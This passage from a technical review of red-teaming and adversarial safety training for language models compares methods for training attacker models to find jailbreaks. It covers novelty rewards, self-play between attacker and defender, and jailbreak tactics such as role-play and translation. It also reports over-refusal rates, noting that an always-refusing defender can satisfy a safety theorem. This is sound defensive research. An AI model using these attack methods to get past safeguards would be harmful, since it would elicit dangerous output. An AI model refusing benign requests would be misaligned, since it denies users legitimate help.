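*WildTeaming at Scale* reports a much better balance, also with supervised training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, but not its benign ones, gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the collection's test jailbreaks and refused 54.4% of the benign lookalikes. When trained on all four kinds of prompt, it gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the jailbreaks and refused 1.6% of the lookalikes. That training used 200,000 safety examples and 300,000 general ones, while Gupta and colleagues used about 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 benign ones. Their small training set may therefore partly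 explain the high refusal rates in the table.

The kind of benign prompt matters too. *CHASE* used ordinary instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset in its supervised stage and no benign prompts in its GRPO stage. The final model refused none of 100 other Alpaca prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and only 8% of those about violence in games or fiction. The benign prompts prevented refusals of similar requests but did little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble an attack.

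The effect of the ratio of harmful to benign prompts is less clear in supervised training. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models on fixed responses to the same prompts, and changing the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% had little effect on safety. Gupta and colleagues saw a large effect, but they compared training on no benign prompts with training on as many benign prompts as harmful ones. The first few benign prompts may account for most of the effect.

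### Protection against attacks from another source

*CHASE* directly tests whether the source of the attacks matters. The researchers ran the same two-stage training twice, once on the trained attacker's rewrites and once on prompts from PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's refusals. They then attacked both models with PAIR and four other methods: TAP, which searches a branching tree of rewrites; AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks; PAP, which uses persuasion; and translation of the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu.

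The scores below are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests. They run from 0 to 1, and a response scores higher if it complies convincingly and in detail.

| Attack | No extra training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on the attacker's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

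Training on PAIR prompts gave strong protection against PAIR but reduced the average score across the other four methods by only 9%, compared with 51% for training on the attacker's rewrites. The paper's overall reductions, 28.6% and 43.2%, show a smaller gap because they include PAIR. The test covers a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the two sets of prompts may have differed in variety as well as origin. Still, a developer who tested the PAIR-trained model only on PAIR would have badly overestimated its safety.

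Even after the broader training on the attacker's rewrites, hand-written role-play jailbreaks from a public benchmark succeeded against the model 27.8% of the time. Ready-made PAIR prompts from the same benchmark never succeeded, but the table shows that live PAIR attacks, which can adapt to the model's refusals, remained effective.

Protection doesn't transfer reliably even between plain and disguised requests. In the *WildTeaming* experiments, a model trained only on WildJailbreak's direct prompts, harmful and benign, still gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the test jailbreaks. A model trained only on the jailbreak-style prompts answered 20.8% of the direct requests in HarmBench, a separate test set. With both kinds, the rates were 1.7% and 3.1%. The full collection also gave some protection against "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of jailbreaks that users wrote and shared. These succeeded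 66.0% of the time after training on the same general data with no safety examples, 36.7% with WildJailbreak's harmful prompts added, and 14.0% with its benign prompts added too. The benign prompts that resemble harmful ones therefore improved protection as well as reducing refusals.

The training method affects transfer too. Kim and colleagues used no PAIR prompts in training, yet their GRPO-trained model resisted 94% of PAIR attacks when its reasoning was properly formatted. A model trained on fixed responses to the same training prompts resisted 73%.

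Some attacks change a request's structure but not its meaning. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that used several turns, several images or a translation with equivalent single-turn, single-image or untranslated versions, and found that the structure changed how safely models responded. WildJailbreak's tactics all come from single-turn text conversations, so adding more prompts of the same kind is unlikely to remove this difference in safety. Broomfield and colleagues instead propose a guardrail that rewrites each request into a structure that is easier to assess.

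## Training a model to find prompts that elicit harm

The rewrites that gave *CHASE* its broader protection came from a trained attacker. Training one takes the same loop as safety training, except that the policy model writes the prompt x and earns more when the reply y, from a target model whose weights stay fixed, is harmful. The attacker maximises

```
average harm(x, y)  −  β · KL(π ‖ ρ)
```

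where π is the attacker and ρ its reference model. The KL penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language. Because the target picks its words at random, the average also runs over its possible replies, which is how *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines a prompt's reward. A prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in five is worth about 0.2, although a single try returns something close to 0 or 1.

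### The original experiment

Perez and colleagues, working at DeepMind, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher as the attacker too. Their classifier had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Before any training, they sampled 500,000 questions from the attacker. The classifier rated 3.7% of the replies offensive, or 18,444. They fine-tuned the attacker on the questions behind those replies and then began reinforcement learning with the reward

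```
r = −log(1 − p)
```

where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Text without a question mark got a fixed low reward. A p of 0.9 earns 2.3 and a p of 0.99 earns 4.6, so the last step from 0.9 to 0.99 pays as much as the whole climb from 0 to 0.9.

With the lightest KL penalty tested, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the heaviest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries. The machine-written questions also covered cases that people had missed, since 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies never appear in the human-written dataset.

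### Why the attacker repeats itself

The average reward weights each prompt's score by the probability that the attacker writes that prompt, so it is highest when the attacker always writes the highest-scoring one. If one prompt scores 0.90 and a thousand others score 0.89, an attacker that maximizes average reward writes the first one every time. If several prompts tie for the highest score, any mix of them gives the same average, but training still favors those that happen to be sampled early. They are reinforced and then sampled more often, which makes the others rarer.

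A KL penalty softens this at a price. Suppose the reference model writes harmless prompts 98% of the time, prompts of type A 1.5% of the time and prompts of type B 0.5% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0.6. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty then gives:

| Prompt type | Reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 0.8% | 74.3% |
| A | 1.5% | 97.6% | 22.9% |
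| B | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Under the light penalty, the attacker writes almost nothing but type A prompts, and under the heavy one it mostly fails. Type B prompts are rare under both. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off in practice. A heavier penalty made prompts more varied but less effective, and no value they tried made them both varied and effective.

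Collapse can also set in before the attacker has found anything. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, trained an attacker against GPT-2-xl, an early model with no safety training. Their reward was, in outline,

```
r = harm(y) + λ · (distance between x and the other prompts in its batch)
```

The distance compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that similar texts get similar lists. With both terms in the reward, 31% of the target's outputs counted as toxic, compared with under 1% without a prompt. Without the distance term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words, and none of the outputs were toxic. The 31% averages two runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference between the two rewards is unlikely to be due to chance.

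More careful training slows the loss of prompt diversity but does not prevent it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success, trained it alongside a defender, and used clipping and other measures to keep the updates stable. In three runs, first-try success against the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while the average distance between prompts for the same request fell by 37–39%. The prompts also grew longer, which may explain part of that drop because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the distance fell by 28–32%. In two of the runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, so the problem could have gone unnoticed in a short run.

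### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues pay the attacker for prompts unlike those it has already written:

```
r = harm(y) − β · log( π(x)/ρ(x) ) − λ_E · log π(x)
      + λ_1 · B_wording(x) + λ_2 · B_meaning(x)

B_wording(x) = − Σ_n SelfBLEU(x, n)
B_meaning(x) = − Σ_x' cos( φ(x), φ(x') )
```

The λ_E term is an entropy bonus. The first novelty term is based on wording. It uses SelfBLEU, which measures how many of the prompt's runs of n words also occur in earlier prompts. The second, in the last line, is based on meaning. It uses the cosine between the embeddings φ of the prompt and each earlier prompt x', which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way.

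An attacker can have high entropy by picking evenly among a thousand prompts without ever finding a new one. A novelty reward makes each prompt worth less as it recurs, which pushes the attacker to find others. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus had no effect on diversity of wording, and all three terms together gave the most diversity. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the curious attacker also drew more toxic replies than the plain one, probably because effective prompts were harder to find there and exploration helped.

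The weights need tuning, though. If novelty pays too well, the attacker writes unusual prompts that don't work.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, start from the observation that a reply with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly a better find than one with 0.83. They stop maximising harm and require only that it be high enough on average:

```
maximise     B_wording(x) + B_meaning(x) − λ_E · log π(x) − β · log( π(x)/ρ(x) )
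subject to   average harm(x, y) ≥ d
```

The two novelty terms also have weights. A second constraint keeps the prompts intelligible. The program enforces the threshold d with an adjustable multiplier like the one in Safe RLHF, which sets a maximum level of harm, but here d is a minimum.

They also changed the meaning term, which weakens as the history grows. Suppose an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to 10,000 earlier ones. After the attacker repeats it 100 times, the average is still only about 0.21, so the repeats earn almost the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues compare each prompt only with its k nearest neighbours in the history:

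```
B_meaning(x) = − (1/k) · Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x') ),  over the k most similar earlier prompts
```

Once k copies exist, the similarity is 1 and the bonus is gone.

Their comparison groups attackers by success rate, which matters because an attacker can always buy diversity by succeeding less. Both diversity scores cover only successful prompts, and higher means more diverse:

| Attacker | Success | Wording | Meaning |
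|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, less weight on harm | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Most of the gain comes from rewarding novelty, with or without the threshold. At high success rates, the threshold makes the prompts much more varied in wording but only slightly more varied in meaning, although a second measure of variety in meaning shows a wider gap (0.110 against 0.076). The threshold's clearer advantage is control over the success rate. The curious attacker with its usual weights lost much of its success rate against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which are harder to attack, while the multiplier in DiveR-CT adjusted to the harder target.

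Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace maximisation altogether. *Stable-GFlowNet* describes training the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

```
π(x) ∝ R(x)
```

Two prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 should then appear in a ratio of three to one, whereas maximising reward would keep only the first. *Active Attacks* uses a version with the same ideal result as the KL formula, but this training can reuse old prompts from a stored buffer. The attackers still tended to settle on a few kinds of harm that were easy to find.

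### Separate goals for each attack

At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took the search for variety away from the attacker. A language model first turned thousands of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data into goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply met it. The attacker then received one goal at a time, with an example prompt, and made several attempts in a row. Its reward was a product:

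```
r = success × similarity to the example × style difference × brevity

success           =  0.5 · goal grader + 0.5 · general moderation score
style difference  =  1 − (highest cosine between style(x) and any earlier attempt's style)
style(x)          =  φ(x) − P·φ(x)
```

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the style term only to later ones. P projects an embedding onto the part associated with the goals, so subtracting that part leaves mostly the prompt's style and less of its goal. Of these rewards, this one comes closest to counting tactics. The brevity term is meant to keep the attacker from appearing more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

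The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the moderation model decided what counted as a success:

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Moderation score only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

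The assigned goals influenced the attacks less than the table suggests. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt attacker and 3% for the other two. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit any reply the moderation model would flag. The success term allows this because it averages two scores, so an attack that misses its goal entirely can still earn half the points. Multiplying the scores would prevent this, but an attacker that rarely met its goal might then get too little reward to learn from.

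In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) replaced the general harm score with a grading rubric that a language model wrote for each goal, and rewarded the attacker only by that rubric. Attack success rose from 34% to 85% on goals used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on goals held out of training. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a language model with rubrics graded the trained goals while simpler detection programs graded the others. Successful prompts became slightly less diverse on average. Adding a diversity reward helped in some runs but made others collapse, so the instability seen in 2023 was still present in 2026.

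### Wording, meaning and tactic

"Diversity" refers to different things in these results, and a gain in one kind can hide a loss in another. Three pairs of harmless prompts show how:

| Pair | Words in common | Topic | Form of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about taxes." / "Write a poem about whales." | 4 | Different | Same |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" / "Cooking time for eggs in hot water?" | 0 | Same | Same |
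| "How long should I boil an egg?" / "Write a poem about how long to boil an egg." | 5 | Same | Different |

An attacker that switched from the poems about taxes and whales to the two plain questions about eggs would produce prompts with more varied wording but less varied meaning. If it then rewrote one of the questions as a poem, it would add a tactic, but the wording would become less varied.

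In one milder case, Zhao and colleagues compared each prompt with the whole history instead of its nearest neighbours. The average distance in meaning, which the attacker was rewarded for, rose from 0.39 to 0.41, while diversity of wording fell from 0.83 to 0.79, though differences this small are close to the variation between runs. Beutel and colleagues found that the curious attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity score. Tava similarly notes that embeddings can make paraphrases of a single template pass as different prompts. Nobody in that study checked the tactics by hand, so the 37–39% loss describes embeddings and may over- or understate how much the tactics narrowed.

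### What a success rate proves

If the classifier has judged the replies correctly, a high success rate shows that the target has at least one weakness, but not how many it has. The attacker with a 96% success rate and a diversity of 0.02 had found essentially one. If a developer fixed it, the rate could fall to nearly zero while every other weakness remained. The rate also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will get harmful replies, because it depends on which prompts the attacker tends to generate.

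The proviso about the classifier is important. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had scored 0% toxic on a standard set of prompts. Of the four replies they print, the one with the highest toxicity score, 94%, explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. The other three are also muddled or overcautious. None of the four is toxic in any ordinary sense, so at least these results reflect weaknesses in the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their attacks with a classifier not used in training, the attacker trained on harm alone lost far more of its success than their own attacker did.

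A low attack success rate proves even less, because the attack itself may have been at fault. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2-xl produced no toxic text in response to the attacker that had collapsed, but plenty in response to the other attacker. In Tava's runs, the original target looked almost safe on the first try until the attacker had trained. Some of Padmakumar and colleagues' held-out goals had a 0% success rate because the step that prepared the attacker's instructions had changed the goal, so the prompts targeted something the detector did not check for.

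Testing can put a statistical limit on the success rate of only the attacker tested. If 3,000 independent prompts from one attacker all fail, its true success rate is probably below 0.1% (with 95% confidence, the limit is about three divided by the number of tries). If the prompts are all versions of the same idea, the test covers that idea thoroughly but no others. Perez and colleagues therefore treat a clean result as evidence only about the kinds of prompt tested. They add that developers are at a disadvantage because they have to prevent every successful attack, while an outside adversary needs only one.

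### Whether the prompts improve safety training

The prompts are more useful as training data than as a measurement. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on ordinary instructions mixed with successful attack prompts, each paired with a refusal. Training on data from any of the attackers made the model more resistant to three outside collections of harmful prompts, and the model kept its general ability. Data from DiveR-CT helped most, followed by data from the curious attacker and then the plain one. This order is what one would expect if diversity matters, but the result may not hold for current chatbots, which are very different from a small GPT-2 model.

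*Active Attacks* reports a larger test with four target models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The defence rate is the share of attacks, drawn from a range of red-teaming methods, that fail to get a harmful reply:

| Source of the safety-training prompts | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
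| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet, with the target retrained periodically | 99.7% |

Even the plain attacker's prompts more than doubled the defence rate, and adding the novelty reward improved it almost no further, unlike in the GPT-2 result. The best method periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarts the attacker so that it has to find different ones. This method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a model trained on this method's prompts. Retraining the target took only 6% more computation and evidently uncovered weaknesses that a diversity objective alone had missed.

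The 99.7% defence rate warrants some caution because Llama Guard 2 both rewarded the attackers and judged the defence, so harmful replies that it misses count as defended. The target also learned from refusals, and the defence rate doesn't measure over-refusal.

Developers already use the method on products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or emails to divert an agent from what its user asked. The attacker had access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all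 Atlas users. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

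## Training attacker and defender against each other

*Active Attacks* periodically retrained the target so that the attacker had to find new weaknesses, but the two models can also train continuously. The simplest version is a zero-sum game in which a classifier scores each exchange. The defender's reward is that score, and the attacker's reward is its negative.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this game to train a single language model as both attacker and defender. They call the method Self-RedTeam and justify it with a theorem about where the game ends.

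### The theorem

Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's response and r(x, y) the score, which is −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. With π_A as the attacker and π_D as the defender, the objective is

```
min over π_A,  max over π_D:   average r(x, y)
```

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The theorem states that at an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

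The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sent x₀ would lower the average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average must already be −1. But then the defender could gain by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

### What the theorem assumes

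The last step works only if a refusal scores at least zero. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because most reward models used in safety training treat a refusal as safe but unhelpful.

Under the same assumption, a defender that refuses everything satisfies the theorem, so the theorem guarantees nothing about over-refusal. Refusing everything can even be an equilibrium if the attacker always sends the same request and the best response to it is a refusal. The attacker can't lower the score by switching prompts, and the defender can't raise it on the only prompt it receives.

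The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, although language models sample their responses. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that with sampled responses, the guarantee covers only the average score on each prompt. If a helpful answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, a defender that answers helpfully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time averages +0.2, which is above zero. An equilibrium can allow this behavior on prompts that the attacker never sends.

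Wen and colleagues close the gap by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. Every response such a defender might give is then safe. But this requirement no longer depends on the attacker. It amounts to assuming that the defender always picks a top-scoring response, which is safe as long as some safe response exists.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Their training also differs from the game they analyse. It includes a small KL penalty, under which the optimal policy still gives some probability to any harmful response that the reference model could write. It also adds reward terms, which they interpret as limits on the allowed policies. The attacker must still write some benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse those. They state that the theorem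 holds unchanged under these limits, but the proof relies on an attacker that sends only x₀ and a defender that refuses everything. The limits can rule out both, so the proof would need some repair.

Finally, "safe" means only that r is not negative. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the defender isn't penalized for producing it and the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it, so the harm could persist even at a perfect equilibrium.

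### The rewards in Self-RedTeam

Each round starts from one of 26,000 plain requests in WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign. Half of each kind go straight to the defender. The attacker rewrites the rest, disguising the harmful requests and making the benign ones look suspicious without adding harmful intent. The attacker and defender both reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

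The defender's reward has two parts. It gains or loses a fixed amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. *MAGIC* uses the same two parts, with sizes of 1 and 0.5, which gives these totals for the defender:

| Response | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmless answer | +0.5 | +1.5 |
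| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of each total, so it also gains when the defender refuses a benign prompt. On an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1.0, while one that refuses only harmful requests averages 1.5. However, a harmless answer to a harmful request scores one point less than a refusal, whereas the Qwen team's hybrid reward usually scores the harmless answer higher.

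The attacker could spoil this balance by turning benign requests into harmful ones, which the defender would be right to refuse. Liu and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness term, which is a bonus when WildGuard's label for the rewritten prompt matches the label of the original request and a penalty when it doesn't. Both roles also get a small reward for using the required format. The faithfulness and format terms are not part of the zero-sum score.

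Because one set of weights learns both roles, Liu and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each role, and they found this critical. An example shows why. Suppose the defender wins 90% of rounds and each win or loss is worth ±1:

| Outcome | Advantage, roles pooled | Advantage, roles separate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender wins | +1 | +0.33 |
| Defender loses | −1 | −3 |
| Attacker wins | +1 | +3 |
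| Attacker loses | −1 | −0.33 |

If the attacker's and defender's rewards were averaged together, training would mostly reinforce whatever the defender usually does and suppress whatever the attacker usually does. Averaging them separately gives the rare successful attack the largest update in both roles. Each average covers a whole batch, so a prompt that always draws harmful responses still contributes to training. It would not under GRPO, which averages over several responses to the same prompt.

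### Safety and conversation quality

For Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut attack success on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%. A defender trained on fixed prompts reached 50.5%. Both of these models also trained on examples of ordinary conversation, which the original model had written itself. Liu and colleagues tested other combinations too. In this table, the third column is the share of benign prompts shaped like jailbreaks that the model answered, and the last is its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. All figures are percentages:

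| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | "Do Anything Now" attack success | Benign prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus conversation | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus conversation | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

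Self-play alone produced the safest model but ruined its conversational ability. Adding the conversation examples restored the win rate but reduced safety on WildJailbreak by ten points. It also eliminated the advantage over the defender trained alone on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B too, self-play with conversation examples beats defender-only training on WildJailbreak but not on "Do Anything Now" or HarmBench's ready-made attacks.

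The loss of conversation quality seems to come from the required reasoning rather than the game, because self-play without reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% with no conversation examples. Dropping the reasoning looks like the better choice for this model. However, it made over-refusal much worse on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 52.8% of benign prompts shaped like jailbreaks, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

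The comparison with defender-only training also has a flaw. All 26,000 training prompts came from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so the defender trained alone apparently never saw a jailbreak prompt. Some of the gap between 37.2% and 50.5% may come from the other defender having practised on jailbreak prompts, which an attacker that was no longer learning could also have supplied.

### Live attacks

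Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished models with PAIR and AutoDAN, both covered earlier, and with X-Teaming. X-Teaming plans a conversation of several turns that leads gradually towards the harmful request. The attack counts as successful if any of ten plans works.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
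| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

PAIR had 39–51% fewer successes, but the multi-turn attack still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model on 40 of 50 harmful requests. That was down from 44, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

### What happens to the attacker

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 prompts from this attacker and about 250 from the self-play attacker into the 35 tactics listed in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The attacker trained against the frozen defender wrapped the request in a detailed story 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic 29.8% of the time. Based on entropy, the effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the attacker with the frozen defender and 4.6 for the self-play attacker. The attacker with the frozen defender also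 kept the request's original intent in only about 60% of its rewrites.

This is better evidence of variety than embedding distances, because GPT-4o classified the tactics themselves, but 4.6 out of 35 is still a narrow range.

Sharing weights between the attacker and defender has its own problems, because behavior learned in one role can carry over to the other. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, 25.3% of its outputs were refusals to write an attack, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models, because the defender's tendency to refuse had carried over. The finished model has also learned to write jailbreaks when given the attacker's instructions, so Liu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards and restricted access.

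### Checks with other judges

WildGuard supplied the reward and also scored much of the evaluation, so Liu and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't depend on it. A version trained with Qwen3Guard did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures. GPT-4o judged the live X-Teaming attacks, and HarmBench's own classifier judged the other live attacks. Liu and colleagues also cite benchmarks with predefined labels, such as XSTest, but those labels describe the prompts, so each response still has to be classified as a refusal or not.

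Two other groups have since tested the Qwen2.5-7B version that Liu and colleagues released. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, used GPT-4o. The original WildGuard figures are in the first column:

| Attack prompts | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
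| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| HarmBench, ready-made attacks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 36.3% → 23.7% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| "Do Anything Now" | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

The improvement holds under every judge on the first three sets, but on "Do Anything Now" it disappears under the other two judges. Differences between runs may partly explain this, since the original figures average several runs and the released model comes from a single run.

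### Separate models: MAGIC

Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull a shared set of weights in conflicting directions. *MAGIC*, from February 2026, gives each role its own model and trains them in turn with GRPO, switching every 15 steps. Before this alternating training, the attacker learns 20 rewriting strategies from examples, including role-play, persuasion and translation. Without this step, a safety-trained model often refuses to attack. Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, supplies the reward, and there is no KL penalty.

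During training, the attacker began to combine strategies it had learned separately, such as role-play followed by translation into French. It also worked on models it had never trained against. With one rewrite per request, it raised attack success from 24.7% to 31.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.8% to 64.2% on a Mistral model. Against its own defender, it did slightly worse than an untrained attacker, succeeding 9.0% of the time compared with 10.5%.

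### Coverage and memory: DACE

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026), which shares several researchers with *MAGIC*, identifies two ways this kind of training can fail. The attacker can end up using only a few strategies, and the defender can forget how to resist old attacks once the attacker stops using them.

To counter the collapse, they divide attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, 120 cells in all. The attacker declares which cell each prompt belongs to and earns a bonus for spreading its attacks:

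```
bonus = (increase in entropy from adding this attack) / (largest increase any cell would give)
```

Entropy here measures how evenly the stored attacks cover the grid. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus of 1, and one that makes the coverage less even earns nothing. Without the division, the bonus would shrink towards zero as training went on, because a single attack barely changes the entropy of a large store. Failed attacks earn half the bonus.

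To counter the forgetting, the defender also trains on old attacks that once succeeded. Each has an estimated threat of

```
(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)
```

A new attack with one success starts with an estimate of 0.67. If it then fails twice, the estimate falls to 0.40, below the cutoff of 0.45, and the program discards it. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so older results count for less. To choose attacks to replay, the program draws a random value around each estimate, with more spread for attacks it has tried less, and picks the attack with the highest value. An attack that failed once by luck therefore still has a good chance of another try.

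The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues took all the figures except their own from *MAGIC*. The two HarmBench rows differ only in the judge, shown in brackets. AutoDAN-Turbo is a version of AutoDAN that retrieves strategies from earlier attempts.

| Attack success | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
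| HarmBench, plain requests (Qwen3Guard) | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, plain requests (GPT-4o) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

Each method improves on the one before it in every row, with little over-refusal. *DACE* still answered 99.4% of the benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks. But the two HarmBench rows use the same 320 requests with different judges, whose results agreed for the original model and differed widely after training. GPT-4o counted only responses with the highest harmfulness score, yet it found 39 fully harmful answers from the *DACE* model to undisguised requests, while Qwen3Guard found about three.

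Overfitting to the training classifier can't fully explain this, because Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for training and shows the same gap. Guard models may share blind spots, or safety training may produce answers that are harder to classify. The strongest results in the table come from Qwen3Guard, which was also the training classifier for *MAGIC* and *DACE*. The gains are smaller on PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which GPT-4o judged.

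*DACE*'s benefit over *MAGIC* also varies by model. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on WildJailbreak is 7.5% for *DACE* and 7.6% for *MAGIC*, but PAIR's success falls from 21.9% with *MAGIC* to 12.5% with *DACE*.

With the coverage bonus, the attacker used more cells, but it rarely used most of the extra ones. In the last 15 steps, *DACE*'s attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*'s. Their entropies were 3.457 and 3.382, respectively, which correspond to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. The replay store gave the defender a wider range of attacks, with an entropy of 4.298, which corresponds to about 74 cells.

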